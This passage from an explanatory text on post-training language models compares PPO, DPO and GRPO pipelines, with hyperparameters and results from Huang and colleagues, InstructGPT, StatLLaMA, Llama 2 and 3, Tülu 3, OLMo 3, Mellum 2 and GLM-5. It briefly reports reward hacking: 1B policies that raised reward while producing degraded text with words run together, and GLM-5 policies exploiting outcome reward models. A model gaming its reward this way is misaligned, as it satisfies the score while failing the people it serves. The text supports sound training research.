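The reward model also depends on the end marker, because it produces a number at every token but learns a meaningful score only there. For one summary ending in "leave me alone?", the numbers were −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker. A response cut off at the length limit has no end marker and so no valid score. Huang and colleagues give these responses a fixed score of −1, which encourages the policy to finish in time. Whether −1 works as a penalty depends on the reward model's scale. The 6.9B reward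 model gave one finished summary a score of −3.4, so an unfinished one, at −1, would have scored higher.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can also break PPO because it gives the same token a slightly different probability on each pass. If a token's probability is 10% in one pass and 13% in the next, the ratio is 1.3, which is outside PPO's usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2 before training has changed any weights. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off. Dropout would add similar noise to DPO's log-ratios.

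The fourth detail, dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each batch, is optional. It made the policies' summaries shorter, and the GPT judge preferred them less often. Length may explain part of this, since judges often favour longer answers.

Correct code did not prevent over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds, and two of the 1B runs ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs earned higher reward even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had started to run words together without spaces. The 1B reward model was also the weakest, with 63% accuracy on validation pairs and about 40% agreement with GPT-3.5, compared with 69% and 77% for the 6.9B model.

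The larger models needed little tuning. The team used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT, reward modelling and PPO at every size, without a sweep, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries nearly 80% of the time. The KL penalty coefficient β was 0.05 throughout, although the standard deviation of the reward models' scores ranged from 1.36 at 2.8B to 1.91 at 6.9B. Relative to that spread, the penalty was about 29% weaker for the 6.9B model than for the 2.8B model, with no obvious harm. This suggests that implementation errors cause some of PPO's reputation for sensitivity. However, most of the other settings came from Stiennon and colleagues, who had done their own sweeps, and the summaries were at most 53 tokens long.

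### What OpenAI tuned for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found that the learning rate made little difference when they trained the reward model, but was much harder to set when they trained the policy with PPO.

| Setting | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO learning rate, 1.3B and 6B | 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ | Without pretraining text, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged |
| PPO learning rate, 175B | 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶ | Only two values because of the computing cost |
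| β | 0 to 2 | Best at about 0.01 to 0.02; poor at 0 and 2 |
| Batch size, 1.3B | 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 512 best |
| Minibatch size, 1.3B | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 32 slightly better than 64 |
| Starting model | One or two epochs of SFT, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text | Little difference |

Mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates made the results less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, runs diverged at learning rates in the upper half of the tested range, measured on a logarithmic scale. The mix also prevented drops in scores on reading-comprehension tests, whereas raising β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not. The same weight for the pretraining text worked at every model size. However, the mix doubled the training time and added two settings, the weight and the amount of pretraining text.

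The unstable 175B reward models were a problem for the second phase because the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. They would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models led to equally strong policies. The team used a single 6B reward model for every policy size, so it did not have to search PPO settings again for each new reward model.

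Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model outside PPO, to choose between SFT models trained with different settings, because its scores predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. A team that uses only DPO has no such scorer unless it trains or borrows one. The reward model could not replace people in choosing PPO settings, because the policy was optimising its scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore used human ratings to compare learning rates, values of β and batch sizes, which made each comparison more expensive than a training run alone.

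### A small team changes method

OpenAI had the compute for these sweeps, but most teams don't. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) adapted Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to statistics and tried both GRPO and DPO. They concluded that GRPO was highly sensitive to its settings and chose DPO for the final model.

They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A setting called the rank determines the size of these matrices. The GRPO configurations differed in rank and in the number of school mathematics problems mixed into the statistics data. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the only SFT model they trained with both methods.

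| Model | GSM8K (mathematics) | AP Statistics | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| After SFT | 58.5 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| SFT and GRPO, rank 32, more mathematics | 55.4 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| SFT and GRPO, rank 8 | 54.0 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| SFT and GRPO, rank 16 | 57.2 | 40.1 | 35.3 |
| SFT and DPO | 57.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 |

GRPO with rank 16 lost five points on ARC, and the other two GRPO configurations lost three to five points on GSM8K. DPO changed every score by less than a point. None of the methods clearly improved the model's knowledge of statistics. The four trained models scored within one question (0.35 points) of each other on the 287-question AP Statistics test. The rank-8 GRPO configuration, which lost 4.6 points on GSM8K here, gained half a point when it started from a different SFT model.

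DPO's results also depended on the starting model. It raised GSM8K scores by 3.6 and 4.4 points when it started from two other versions of the Instruct model after SFT. In two pipelines that began with the untuned base model, it lowered scores by 6.0 and 9.5 points, more than any GRPO run did. Zeng and Huang suspect that the model in the first pipeline followed instructions too poorly to learn from preference pairs. The model in the second had been through instruction training, and they attribute its decline to poorly integrated knowledge. These results weaken the claim that DPO is stable in general, but they don't show that it is less stable than GRPO, because DPO started from a wider range of models.

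The team also used different training data for GRPO and DPO. The reported configurations do not vary GRPO's learning rate, β or group size, and the researchers say limited resources prevented full sweeps and repeated runs. Their report is better evidence of how a small team chooses a method than of which method is better. After three disappointing configurations, switching to DPO took fewer resources than continuing to search.

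### Reading a published recipe

A released model's recipe shows that a method worked well enough for the developers to use it, but not that the alternative would have done worse, because developers rarely train the final model both ways. Their choice also depends on constraints that have little to do with quality, such as available memory, existing code and the number of engineers who can debug reinforcement learning. Most reports give the final settings but only some of the rejected values.

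Mahadik and colleagues note that teams often reuse settings that worked for a related model. A value such as β = 0.1 may therefore be popular because teams copied it rather than because many independent searches found it.

Teams seldom publish failed runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book-length account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, is an exception. It has chapters on rewards that stay at zero at the start of training, a recommended practice that stalled learning, and runs that were stable but learned nothing. Several of these problems arise with verifiable rewards, so a team can run into them without training a reward model.

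### From PPO to DPO at Meta

Meta moved from the two-stage pipeline to DPO between two generations of its Llama chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, used because it was hard for a single model to do well on both. The team trained each for one epoch because longer runs had led to overfitting. As the policy improved, its responses became less like those in the reward models' training data, so the team kept collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward models. This resembles the batched process that Ziegler and colleagues had recommended.

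The team produced five successive versions of the chat model. Until the fourth, they used only rejection sampling, which, like RAFT, fine-tunes the policy on the best of several sampled responses. They then added PPO. They rescaled the reward scores to keep training stable and to balance them against the KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models.

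For Llama 3, Meta replaced PPO with DPO. Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues write in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that they also explored PPO, but DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of following precise instructions. They give no scores or PPO settings for this comparison, so readers can't tell how thoroughly they tuned PPO. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the largest Llama 2 model, which made the memory for PPO's extra networks more of a burden.

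Meta still trained a reward model. In each of six rounds, the policy typically generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt, and the reward model was used to select the best one for SFT. DPO then trained the policy on human preference pairs, mainly the most recent ones, which came from the best models of earlier rounds. The reward model influenced the policy only through the choice of SFT data. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, selecting the best of 30 responses produces a KL divergence of at most 2.4 from the policy that generated them, which limited how far the policy could exploit the reward model's errors in each round.

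Meta had to modify DPO before it worked well. Some models repeated themselves at the end of a response or stopped abruptly, so Meta excluded tokens that control formatting, such as the end marker, from the loss. These tokens appear in both responses of a pair, so the loss raises and lowers their probability at the same time. Meta also added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop the chosen responses from becoming less likely. The final learning rate was 10⁻⁵ and β was 0.1. Switching to DPO removed the critic and the clip range, but it added the SFT weight and kept the reward model's own settings.

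### DPO before verifiable rewards

In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained Llama 3.1 models with SFT, then length-normalised DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In an earlier comparison at the institute, PPO had slightly outperformed DPO. For Tülu 3, the team tried DPO, SimPO and PPO again, with several values of β, and chose length-normalised DPO because it was simpler than PPO and needed less compute.

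The final DPO learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70B model. Meta used 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama 3, 20 times the 8B rate, although both teams started from models of the same family. Their losses, data and batches differed, so neither rate is wrong, but using one team's rate in the other's recipe could produce a very different training run.

The Tülu team used PPO for the last stage and tried four values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. They also trained a reward model, which they used to initialise the critic. Adding its scores to the verifiable reward gave worse results than using the verifiable reward alone. This fits the experiments on programming and mathematics, where an exact check left little for a learned reward model to add.

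*Olmo 3* (2025), by the same institute's Team Olmo, keeps this order of stages but replaces PPO with a version of GRPO, which has no critic. Many of its preference pairs need no judge or reward model, because the chosen response comes from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a very small one. The team tuned the DPO learning rate and the number of pairs, since more pairs did not always help. During reinforcement learning, programs check answers in mathematics and code, and a general language model instead of a reward model scores open-ended chat.

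### Two recipes from 2026

JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, used neither DPO nor a reward model for Mellum 2. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the team went straight from SFT to a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards. A program could check the answer to every prompt in their training data, so they didn't have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". They ran this stage twice, once for a model that answers directly and once, with harder problems, for a model that reasons first. This approach is harder to adopt for a team whose prompts include requests for advice or stories, because a program can't easily check those answers.

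The Chinese developer Z.ai also needed rewards for such open-ended requests. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a general reinforcement-learning stage that aims to improve correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks. The stage combines fixed rules, outcome reward models that score a response, and generative reward models. The developers report that outcome reward models give a steady signal and train efficiently, but that policies exploit them more easily. They describe the combination as essential for stable training. It requires training and balancing more than one learned reward model.

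GLM-5's developers found that training only on model-generated responses tends to make the writing wordy and formulaic, so they added responses written by human experts as examples of style. The reward models alone therefore did not keep the policy's style close to human writing.

| Model | Learned reward model | What it does | Training after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Two | Picks responses for rejection sampling; provides PPO's reward | Rejection sampling, then PPO |
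| Llama 3 (2024) | Yes | Picks responses for SFT | DPO, in rounds |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Yes | Provides the critic's starting weights | DPO, then PPO with verifiable rewards |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | No; a general language model judges chat | – | DPO, then a version of GRPO |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | No | – | A version of GRPO with verifiable rewards |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Outcome and generative reward models | Provide part of the reward | Includes a general reinforcement-learning stage with mixed rewards |

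Two of the three recipes with a DPO stage also include a learned reward model, so developers who adopted DPO did not always avoid training one. The two recipes without a learned reward model rely on answer checks, and OLMo 3 also uses a language-model judge for chat. These six recipes are not a representative sample, and the developers of the most capable closed models publish far less about their training.
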